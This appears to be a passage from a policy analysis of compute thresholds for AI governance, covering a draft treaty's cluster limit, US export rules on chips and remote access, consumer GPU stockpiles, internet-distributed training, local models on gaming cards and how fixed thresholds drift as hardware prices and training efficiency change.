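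The opposite complaint is that the limit also affects businesses such as internet cafés and animation studios. The drafters say that small clusters may have to move into a larger data centre, where their owners would keep ownership of the chips and use them remotely. They don't consider this too burdensome because cloud customers already work this way. An animation studio could probably do the same, but an internet café would be selling a service that its customers could use at home.

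The notes to the treaty also describe a more gradual start. Instead of giving everyone 120 days, governments could begin with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, move to those above 10,000 in the next thirty, and reach smaller ones later. But this would give a government more time to hide chips.

### The dispute over eight chips

An earlier version of the limit appeared in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with today's methods would kill everyone. They suggest that international monitoring might begin at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024. People who hear only "more than eight GPUs" tend to picture gaming cards, and the book's defenders complain that they mistake a limit on data-centre hardware for a ban on ordinary computers.

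The book's online appendix argues that the limit would have few side effects. An H100 costs around $30,000, needs the power and cooling of a data centre, and is tens to thousands of times better at AI work than the main processor of a consumer computer. Critics replied that the H100 should be compared with gaming cards, because anyone who came near the limit with consumer hardware would use those. A contributor to the appendix partly agreed, and said an H100 is probably less than ten times better than a top consumer GPU. But he defended the comparison with ordinary computers because it shows how much of a burden the treaty would be. He thought a ban on the best gaming cards would be bearable, while a ban on laptops would be extremely burdensome or impossible.

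The critics are right about the size of the gap. By TPP, an H100 is 3 times as fast as an RTX 4090 and 2.4 times as fast as an RTX 5090. One critic said the main difference was memory; an H100 has 80 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 has 24 and an RTX 5090 has 32. It takes 24 RTX 4090s or 19 RTX 5090s to exceed the TPP of eight H100s. A normal gaming PC has only one card, but a small rendering company might have close to that many.

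The phrase "most advanced GPUs from 2024" is also ambiguous. The appendix uses the H100 as its example, but Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024. Eight B200s equal 18 H100s, which is more than the later treaty allows. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the chip and stating its TPP.

### The US limit for overseas data centres

The US rule of November 2026 has a much higher limit, 12 million "aggregate TPP". While the treaty adds up the chips in a place, the US rule adds up the computing power that data centres outside the United States provide to companies from Macau, China, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries under a US arms embargo. An operator with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the limit.

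An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by dividing the chips among several buildings. The total includes "linked data centers", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains as separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A digital link is enough. The definition has no speed threshold like the treaty's 25 gigabits, so it depends on how the sites work together rather than how fast the cable is.

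WhiteFibre already offers customers two data centres, 83 kilometres apart, as a single cluster joined by its new network, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Two foreign sites run this way would clearly count as one. It is less clear whether the chips would be counted together if two unconnected operators each rented out 400 H100s and the customer linked them.

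The US rule first applies a threshold to each chip and adds up only those that remain, but the treaty's limit can cover groups of chips that no rule covers individually. For example, the RTX 4090D adds nothing to the US total if the 2023 exemption still stands, but 54 of them form a covered cluster under the treaty.

Exceeding 12 million TPP takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or five of its 72-chip racks, according to National Law Review. The next table converts all the limits, including a withdrawn US allowance, into numbers of gaming cards.

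| Limit | TPP | H100s | RTX 4090s | RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 126,592 | 8 | 24 | 19 |
| Draft treaty | 253,184 | 16 | 48 | 38 |
| US rule, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 | 2,270 | 1,790 |
| Withdrawn US allowance, per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 5,090 | 4,010 |

No hobbyist has 2,270 RTX 4090s, which would fill more than 280 eight-card servers and draw about a megawatt, but this is still small by industry standards. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and WilmerHale calls the new limit notably low.

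The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with an exception, since withdrawn, for small orders. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), exporters could split a recipient's yearly total across any number of shipments. The recipient had to sign a certification, and according to JD Supra, BIS had to be notified before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s.

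BIS's new limit of 12 million isn't really comparable with the old limit of 26.9 million. The old limit applied to shipments and reset every January, so a recipient could have built up more than 5,000 H100s in three years without a licence. The new one applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use at the same time, so a data centre that serves none of them can grow to any size without a licence under this control. Removing the exception also changed little in practice, because BIS had never enforced the licence requirement it applied to.

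Exports to a small operator may need a licence even if it stays below 12 million TPP. BIS reads an older rule, from 2023, as covering exports to a data centre of any size where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. If a company in Europe bought 100 RTX 4090s and rented most of them to one Chinese customer, it would have only 4 percent of the new limit, but its supplier could still need a licence. The new rule would not apply to the same cards inside the United States because it covers only foreign data centres.

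The amount also depends on how the customer uses the chips. Computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS. Inspectors couldn't determine the chips' use by counting the cards in the room.

BIS may not have the authority to regulate the renting of computing power. The agency used to advise that its export rules didn't cover this service, and it supported a bill that would have given it the authority, but Congress hasn't passed it. Data centres that already provide restricted companies with this much computing power have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) lists as an open question what happens to those whose applications are still pending on that date.

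## What consumer hardware can do for AI

A limit of 48 gaming cards makes sense only if that many cards can do something worth worrying about. Anyone who wants governments to count consumer hardware has to show that people own a lot of it, that they can combine it for serious training, that a single machine can run a capable model, and that the danger is great enough to justify the counting. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

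### How much computing power consumers own

Manufacturers shipped roughly 79 million graphics cards for desktop PCs in 2024 and 2025, based on counts by the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. They shipped 18.2 million in the first half of 2024 and 8.1 million in the third quarter, according to TechPowerUp. PC Gamer reports 11.48 million for the fourth quarter of 2025, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about 8.4 million for the fourth quarter of 2024. Jon Peddie Research (2025) puts the third quarter of 2025 at 12.0 million, 2.8 percent above the second. The total assumes about 9 million for the first quarter of 2025.

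The number of older cards still in use is much less certain. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* forecasts an installed base of 193 million cards at the end of 2030. The firm's December 2025 forecast was 152 million at the end of 2029. Today's total is probably between 150 and 220 million.

The shipment figures aren't split by model, so the average TPP is a guess. Most people don't buy the top card. By Nvidia's advertised speeds, the RTX 4060 has a TPP of about 970, the RTX 5060 about 1,230 and the RTX 5070 about 1,980. Many cards from before 2018 have no special circuits for AI arithmetic and have a TPP below 200. The table converts three sets of guesses into H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of cards by the average TPP and dividing by 15,824.

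| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards sold in 2024 and 2025 | 79 million | 79 million | 79 million |
| Their average TPP | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Older cards in use | 70 million | 100 million | 140 million |
| Their average TPP | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Total in H100-equivalents | 6.3 million | 10.7 million | 17.1 million |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of dedicated AI chips by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Its *AI Chip Sales* data draws on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch puts most of its figures within a factor of about 1.5 and doesn't subtract retired chips.

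On the middle estimate, consumers own about half as much computing power as companies have bought in AI chips. If the errors in the two estimates compound, the ratio could be as low as 20 percent or as high as 130 percent. The consumer estimate also leaves out gaming laptops, consoles and Macs, so the true total is higher. But the ratio is probably falling, because AI chip sales have grown much faster than graphics card shipments. Epoch notes that chips sold in the last two years make up a large majority of the stock of AI chips.

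The total is large, but nobody controls it. The middle estimate works out to 0.06 H100-equivalents per card, and the owners bought most of those cards to play games. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, gives an idea of how much computing power a popular cause can gather. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That was more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time, but it equals only about 2,500 H100s at full speed, or 0.02 percent of the middle estimate. Cards were slower then, so this slightly understates what a similar project could gather today, but reaching 1 percent would still take far more successful recruitment.

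### A stockpile of gaming cards

A buyer with enough money can buy consumer GPUs instead of recruiting volunteers who own them. The 2024 IAPS study of consumer GPUs simulates how many high-end cards Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 in three scenarios. In the baseline scenario, they import cards legally and try not to provoke stricter controls. In the "massive investment" scenario, they spend heavily and still keep broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because BIS would almost certainly react, and uses it as an upper bound. In the "improved enforcement" scenario, they can get fewer cards legally and have to smuggle some of the rest.

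In the simulations, the stockpile contains hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by a factor of about three, for example from a million cards to about 320,000.

Consumer cards are attractive for AI because they are cheap. IAPS found that a high-end consumer card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre GPU and offered about three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. When training large models, however, a data-centre GPU would be about three times as fast as a consumer card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. At a tenth of the price, consumer cards would still provide more than three times as much training per dollar spent on chips in 2025, and about twice as much in 2035 if the price ratio stayed the same. The costs of servers, electricity and engineers would reduce that advantage. IAPS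 expects the practical problems, such as drivers and the shape of the cards, to be manageable with substantial effort.

IAPS thought the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. It would not be enough to keep up with the best models, and it would amount to at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS forecast from China's own AI chips.

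Events have overtaken several of these forecasts:

- OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A stockpiler who reached IAPS's five-year goal in 2029 would be about four years behind.
- IAPS assumed that China couldn't legally import the most advanced AI chips. The BIS rule of January 2026 opened a route for Nvidia's H200. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the maximum at 890,000 chips, which would increase China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. By TPP, that many H200s equal 2.1 million RTX 5090s. BIS still has to approve the licences, but a buyer who can get H200s has little reason to hoard gaming cards.
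- The hardware gap has widened faster than the study suggested, at least on paper. The H100 has 3 times the TPP of the RTX 4090. The B200 has 5.4 times that of the RTX 5090. The IAPS figures are for actual training speed, so this isn't a direct test of the forecast for 2035.
- Cards have become more expensive. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 offers 6.4 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 at $30,000. At three times the launch price, the advantage shrinks to 2.1. Sales of top cards nevertheless jumped in 2026 as prices rose, and Peddie suspects that buyers were trying to get in before the next increase.

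The study's main conclusion, that a determined buyer could assemble a lot of useful computing power from products anyone can buy in a shop, probably still holds. But it supports monitoring bulk orders more than registering individual cards, because the stockpiler in the simulations needs importers, warehouses and data centres. IAPS asks BIS to monitor the flow of consumer GPUs to countries of concern, but doesn't propose a registry of individual owners.

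### Training over the internet

Cards that stay in their owners' homes can also train one model together, at least in principle, but the connections between them are slow. Epoch puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second and calculates that, with the simplest method, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over such connections would take 5,000 years. Researchers have since found ways to send far less data, and several groups have trained models over the internet.

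A common rule of thumb puts the work in a training run at six operations per weight for every token of training text. For Covenant-72B, which finished in early 2026, that gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

| Run | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | data-centre GPUs |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 20 groups of eight B200s |
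| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes its training run as substantially larger than any earlier run on globally distributed hardware, and reports results competitive with models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres. Each participant had eight B200s, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Most people could not afford such a server, so the run does not show that anyone can now help train a large model, although it is often cited as proof of that. Import AI also judged that the model would have been pleasant to use in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned by 2026.

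Pluralis-8B is the more relevant case. *Agora* (2026), the paper on its training run, reports that participants joined and left freely over 40 days. Each machine held only one part of the model, so a card with little memory could take part, and no single party ever had all the weights. The finished model came close to one trained in the normal way.

The run used little hardware. The group processed about 170,000 tokens per second, at 4.2 tokens for each trillion operations the pooled machines could theoretically perform, which implies a pool of about 40,000 trillion FLOP/s. That is equivalent to 41 H100s if the paper uses 16-bit speeds. The run was 63 percent as efficient as an H100 cluster, so about 26 H100s in one room could have done the same work. Matching three or four servers with strangers' gaming cards is a technical achievement, but the run used almost 20,000 times less computation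 than a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

According to the Epoch analysis, published in December 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models. The computation used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

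Epoch AI doesn't expect the trends to continue for that long. It thinks the technical obstacles are manageable even at frontier scale, but that growth is limited by how much hardware these projects can attract. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4. One with about $30 billion of equipment, as much as Bitcoin mining has, could reach 3 × 10^27. Between these two cases, Epoch AI sees room for the networks to grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, and concludes that they are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

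The runs in the table suggest slower growth than the earlier trend of 20 times a year. Covenant-72B used 8 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which finished about 16 months earlier. At the trend's rate, it would have used more than 50 times as much. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they show that growth doesn't always keep to the old one.

Consumer cards have an extra handicap, because they need many more participants for the same total. With one popular method, going from one group of machines to eight costs about as much performance as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch's rough extrapolation to 10,000 groups is a factor of 6. (Pluralis divides the work differently, so the penalty may not carry over.)

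Large volunteer runs are also hard to keep secret. Pluralis had a public dashboard, and needed something like it to attract participants. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice attempts to pool large amounts of consumer hardware, but warn that such pooling, if it became effective, would cause major problems for any inspection system. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B would both have needed approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but neither comes near the EU's training threshold.

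### What fits on one card

Training needs many machines, but running a finished model may need only one. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to fit on a single top gaming card take 6 to 12 months to match the performance of the best model in the world.

Epoch began with memory. It assumed that the owner compresses the model to about 4 bits per weight, or 0.54 bytes with some overhead, and that the card also needs room for the conversation so far and for the software. For a model with 27 billion weights on an RTX 4090, in binary gigabytes (GiB):

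13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (conversation) + 2.0 (software) = 22.2 GiB

The card has 22.4 GiB of memory, which limits it to models with about 27 billion weights. The limit for the RTX 5090 is about 40 billion. Epoch then found the best downloadable models below these sizes, drew one trend line through their test scores and another through the scores of the best models of any size, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

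The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. It was 6.3 months on an index compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, which isn't independent evidence because it includes both tests. On LMArena, where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the lag was 12.4 months but shrinking, because the small models were improving faster.

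Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. The LMArena result also suggests this. Epoch also allowed memory for a conversation of only about 8,000 tokens, but today's reasoning models can write 20,000 before they answer, which would take 15 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB. On the same assumptions, the largest model for an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion weights, and for an RTX 4090 only about 11 billion. This would matter more for long tasks that a model works on by itself than for short questions.

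As of the end of October 2026, Epoch AI had not updated its single-card figure. Its later work compares downloadable models of any size with closed ones. In May 2026 it estimated that downloadable models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, but the best downloadable models are generally far too big for one card.

Other evidence suggests that single machines can run increasingly capable models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article by a Hugging Face community member, tracks the best model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 10 to 47, even though the memory of the most expensive MacBook Pro did not increase. The 2026 model needed very heavy compression to fit. Ordinary businesses are also interested in running models locally. *Private LLM Inference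 on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) tests four downloadable models on three gaming cards, from the RTX 5060 Ti to the RTX 5090, for small companies that don't want to send their data to a cloud provider.

This is the best-supported of the claims, but it gives little support to the argument that governments should count hardware. If one card is enough, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents wouldn't cover it, and neither would any other cluster threshold. A count would have to include every gaming PC and many laptops, and the authorities would then know who had a graphics card but not what the owner was running on it.

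### Is the risk worth the cost of counting?

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, support the regulation of AI through hardware but recommend leaving out small-scale computing, so that the rules burden only a few big operators. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, draw the line at thousands of AI chips in use for several months. They treat this narrow scope as a safeguard, because inspection can expose private information, slow down innovation and concentrate power. (The two papers share some authors, so they aren't fully independent.)

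Baker and colleagues exempt small activities, which isn't quite the same as exempting small machines. They also want countries to verify that nobody has a large, decentralised collection of AI chips that could be used for violations. Someone would therefore have to monitor whether gaming cards are being brought together, even if no one counted them individually.

Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful that any fixed exemption can last. They think the amount of hardware that needs monitoring depends on what people fear. If the worry is whoever has the most capable model at a given moment, monitoring the largest operators may be enough, because they will benefit from better methods as much as anyone else. If some fixed level of ability is dangerous, monitoring has to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing what it takes to reach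 that level. They don't claim to know where the threshold should be. Monitoring the world's 50 largest data centres might be enough in the favourable case, but they think inspectors will more likely need to cover much more, especially over time.

For training, the exemption looks right at present. Pluralis-8B is the best demonstration so far of training on mostly consumer cards, and it produced a small model that posed no obvious danger. A government that regards 10^25 FLOP as the point where serious risk begins can ignore gaming cards for years. A government that accepts the treaty's much lower limits has to consider them now, because hobbyists have already passed the level that requires approval, though they were a factor of 39 short of the ban at 10^24 FLOP.

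Running downloaded models poses a separate and less hypothetical danger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Another study that month found that the same model's hacking abilities were only 6 to 7 months behind those of the best closed models. If the single-card lag from 2025 still holds, models with similar abilities could run on a gaming card fairly soon, although long hacking tasks need a lot of memory.

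A register of gaming cards would probably not help with this. Registering 180 million cards at five minutes each would take their owners 15 million hours, and people likely to misuse a model would be less likely than other owners to register. A government could do more by testing models before their developers release the weights, or by getting security fixes to users faster.

Hardware still limits some kinds of misuse, even if the model itself is free, because they need thousands of copies working at once and a single card runs only one or a few. But thousands of copies also need a room full of machines and a lot of electricity, so this is again an argument for counting large collections of cards. Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring might have to extend to personal laptops if small models ever became catastrophically dangerous to run, and say that governing AI would then be much more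 difficult. A government in that position would want to know where the cards were, but it would also be trying to control models that millions of people could already have copied to a memory stick.

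## How a fixed threshold changes meaning over time

Threshold drift is a change in what a fixed threshold covers, caused by changes in hardware and training methods. European lawmakers agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when only a few models had passed that level. Less than two years later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, cited aggressive projections of hundreds of such models by 2026.

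Drift has several causes, and they call for different corrections.

| What changes | Effect on a fixed threshold | Pressure on the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Each chip gets faster | Ordinary products cross a chip threshold, and fewer of them make a covered cluster | Raise it |
| A dollar buys more computing power | More people can afford to cross a cluster or training threshold | Raise it to spare them, or keep it because more people could now do harm |
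| A given capability takes less computation | Models below a training threshold become more capable | Lower it |
| The largest training runs grow | A training threshold covers more models and no longer singles out the leaders | Raise it |

Two goals a regulator might have for consumer hardware conflict directly. Leaving gamers alone requires raising a hardware threshold as gaming cards improve, while keeping a certain kind of model out of reach requires lowering it as training methods improve.

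The threshold would have to fall much faster to offset better training methods than it would have to rise to keep pace with gaming cards. Between the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose by 27 percent, or about 11 percent a year. A cluster threshold would have had to rise at the same rate to keep the same number of top cards below it. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) puts the decline at about sixfold. To keep the same models out of reach, the threshold would have to fall by two thirds a year on the lower estimate and by five sixths on the higher one.

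### The 4,800 line and the one above it

The main US chip threshold has been 4,800 TPP since October 2023. The H100 had 3.3 times that much then, and the newer B200 has 7.5 times as much. But the threshold has hardly moved relative to gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was the only gaming card of its generation above the threshold, and the same is true of the RTX 5090.

Nvidia's second-best gaming card is getting closer to the 4,800 threshold. Based on Nvidia's advertised speeds, its TPP rose 15 percent between generations, from about 3,120 for the RTX 4080 to about 3,600 for the RTX 5080. Two more gains of that size would bring it very close to 4,800. At the usual pace of about two years per generation, that would happen around 2029, unless Nvidia limited the card's AI speed as it did with the RTX 5090D.

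In January 2026 BIS kept this threshold and added a higher one. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for China, but it now decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the exporter meets the rule's conditions. These limits are just above the specifications of existing products. AMD's MI325X, one of BIS's two examples, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

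According to BIS's summary, the easier review is only for chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. This should stop manufacturers from designing new chips to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the 4,800 threshold. The rule also covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse requests to send the same chip to China from another country.

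The 4,800 threshold has not changed, and an H200 still needs a licence for China, as it did before January 2026. But an exporter who applies now has a reasonable chance of approval, whereas refusal used to be almost certain. The RTX 5090 is also below both new limits, so an exporter who couldn't use the NAC exception for gaming cards could presumably apply for a licence this way.

### Are prices really falling?

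Over the long run, the computing power a dollar buys has grown. An older Epoch AI study found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. A chart by Ponce, based on Epoch data, shows a similar trend for consumer cards. Nvidia's GTX 280 offered roughly 500 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008, and AMD's RX 7900 XTX offered more than 50 billion in 2022. That hundredfold gain, adjusted for inflation, works out to a doubling every 2.1 years.

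For AI chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown faster, at 49 percent a year, doubling every 1.7 years (the plausible range is 1.4 to 2.3). It grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Buyers got most of the gain by switching to newer models, because old chips didn't get much cheaper. Epoch's price for an H100 falls only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

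Epoch's series ends in 2025 and doesn't include gaming cards, whose prices then rose sharply, contrary to the series' trend. Nvidia's list price for the RTX 5090 is $1,999 in the United States and €2,099 in Germany. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* put the cheapest new one at $4,999 and €4,850 in early September 2026. A year earlier the American price had been $2,250. TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026) reported that the German price had passed €5,200 by September 11. Hardwareluxx's *Micro Center lässt RTX-5090-Käufer eine Erklärung unterschreiben* later found no card below €5,984.99.

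List prices are a poor guide to what buyers pay. On January 30, 2026, Nvidia still sold its own version of the RTX 5090 in Germany for the list price of €2,099, but the batch sold out in eight minutes, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5090 and 5080 Founders Edition GPUs with MSRP prices*. Other RTX 5090s in American shops already cost at least 75 percent more than the list price.

Prices rose less for smaller cards at first. In September the RTX 5080 cost 55 percent more than its list price and the entry-level RTX 5050 only 20 percent more. The increases then spread. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which compares the cheapest cards in stock in ten countries, found in early November that prices had risen 35 percent in three months. The cheapest RTX 5050 in the United States went from $310 to $420 in one month.

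Most reports blame graphics card price increases on a memory shortage caused by AI data centres buying so much of the supply. Tom's Hardware says the price of ordinary computer memory rose by 500 percent in a year. But Kundu, in *A $5,000 RTX 5090?*, cites reports from around the start of 2026 that manufacturers had fixed their contract prices for graphics memory before the shortage began, so memory costs weren't behind the increases they were planning.

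Nvidia sells the RTX 5060 Ti with either 8 or 16 gigabytes of memory on the same chip. The 16-gigabyte version cost $49 more at list price, but by September 2026 the difference was $261. Buyers were paying that difference for memory, though the comparison doesn't show whether it grew because of higher costs or higher demand. Hardwareluxx mentions both, and notes that the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes make it attractive for AI work.

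The next table compares the RTX 5090's computing power per dollar with that of the H100 and the GB300, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. The figures for both data-centre chips are derived from Epoch's estimates.

| Hardware | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|
| H100 at its 2025 price | 0.61 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 1.42 |
| RTX 5090 at list price | 3.35 |
| RTX 5090 in September 2026 | 1.34 |

At list price, the gaming card was more than twice as good a deal as the GB300, but by September 2026 it was a slightly worse one. Epoch's prices are for large buyers and exclude the server. Gaming cards are no longer a bargain, though someone who can't legally buy a GB300 might still want them.

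### Four kinds of price

The retail price matters most for a hobbyist, and in Germany the RTX 5090 sold for about €6,000 in late 2026. Few people would pay more for a used card than for a new one, so that was also roughly the most a used one could sell for. Someone who bought one of Nvidia's own cards for €2,099 in January could probably have sold it at a profit months later. Owners have less reason to throw away old graphics cards when the cards don't lose value as they normally do.

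A company that needs computing power for one training run will look at rental prices instead. In late 2025 cloud companies advertised H100s for anywhere from about $2 to more than $6 an hour. At $3 an hour and half the chip's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a dollar buys about 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP. This is the cost per operation, and it allows a training threshold to be expressed in money:

| Training run | Cost at $3 per H100-hour |
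|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $17,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $168 million |

Training on 8-bit numbers could halve these amounts. They exclude staff, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run.

The cost of a given AI capability can fall much faster than the cost per operation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, far faster than hardware alone could explain. This price covers using a finished model, not training one, and the estimate predates most of the 2026 price rise. Still, a person in 2026 could easily have paid more than twice as much as before for a graphics card but less for the same answer from an online service.

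### A worked example

The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 to reach in 2025. Suppose that cost halves every d years. After t years it is

cost = $500,000 × 2^(−t/d)

It reaches a tenth of the starting value, $50,000, when 2^(t/d) equals 10, which happens after about 3.3d years.

| Trend | d | Years until $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips since 2023 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Machine-learning GPUs, older study | 2.07 | 6.9 |
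| All GPUs, older study | 2.46 | 8.2 |

Starting from 2025, the cost would reach $50,000 between about 2031 and 2033. The formula assumes a steady trend, but the trend has not been steady even for data-centre chips. It also assumes that small buyers pay the same prices as large ones. By Epoch's figures, 16 H100-equivalents of GB300s already cost about $180,000 at the end of 2025, but Nvidia sells these chips mostly in racks of 72, and one rack is far above the treaty's limit.

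The 38 RTX 5090 gaming cards that together exceed the limit cost $76,000 at list price but $190,000 in September 2026. If prices now started to fall at the rates in the table, the total would take between 2.2 and 3.3 years to return to $76,000. The 2026 price rise therefore gives regulators a few more years at most, and it had no effect on the cards people already owned.

Better training methods have a much larger effect. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after t years is worth 10^24 × 6^t FLOP at the starting level of efficiency. After two years:

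10^24 × 6² = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

A developer could then stay just under the treaty's limit and train a model that would have been well above the EU's threshold two years earlier. With threefold growth, the result is 9 × 10^24, slightly below the EU's threshold.

This step assumes that the rate continues, that the developer knows the best methods, and that those methods work as well in small runs as in large ones. Erben and colleagues expect more efficient techniques to work at all sizes, but they point out that testing this at the frontier is prohibitively expensive. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A regulator might get little warning of the next jump.

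The same arithmetic applies to the cluster limit. To offset two years of sixfold annual gains, the limit of 253,184 TPP would have to fall by a factor of 36, to about 7,033 TPP, which is just above the 6,704 TPP of a single RTX 5090. With threefold annual gains, the limit would fall to about 28,100 TPP, and five RTX 5090s would exceed it.

New number formats also change what a fixed threshold means. The estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the treaty's ban assumes 8-bit arithmetic, but newer chips, including the RTX 5090, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers. At the same TPP, 4-bit arithmetic allows twice as many operations per second as 8-bit, which cuts the two years to one. Training at 4 bits is harder, but Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained a 12-billion-weight model mostly this way.

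Scher and colleagues want to stop efficiency from growing by banning research into better training methods. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but believe that the limits on hardware would otherwise become useless. If the ban worked, only the slower hardware drift would remain. If researchers carried on in secret or in a country outside the treaty, the cluster limit would lose its meaning within a few years, even if inspections were perfect.

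### Training thresholds and the frontier

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first training threshold to take effect, at 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined 10^26 FLOP with a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it, as Pistillo and colleagues recount. The state's current law, SB 53 of 2025, also uses 10^26.

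SB 1047's cost test would also have raised its effective compute threshold as prices fell. At $3 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $168 million, which is above the bill's $100 million minimum. If the cost halved every 1.7 years, the same run would fall below that minimum in about 15 months, and the bill would no longer cover it. The threshold would have kept rising without a vote, while better methods were making each FLOP more useful.

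Lawmakers chose these numbers partly because they expected frontier models to keep using more computation. Erben and colleagues reported that the computation used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, and therefore recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 covered too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted officials to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

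Frontier training compute has grown less regularly since then. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If the earlier pattern had held, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, in a remark quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

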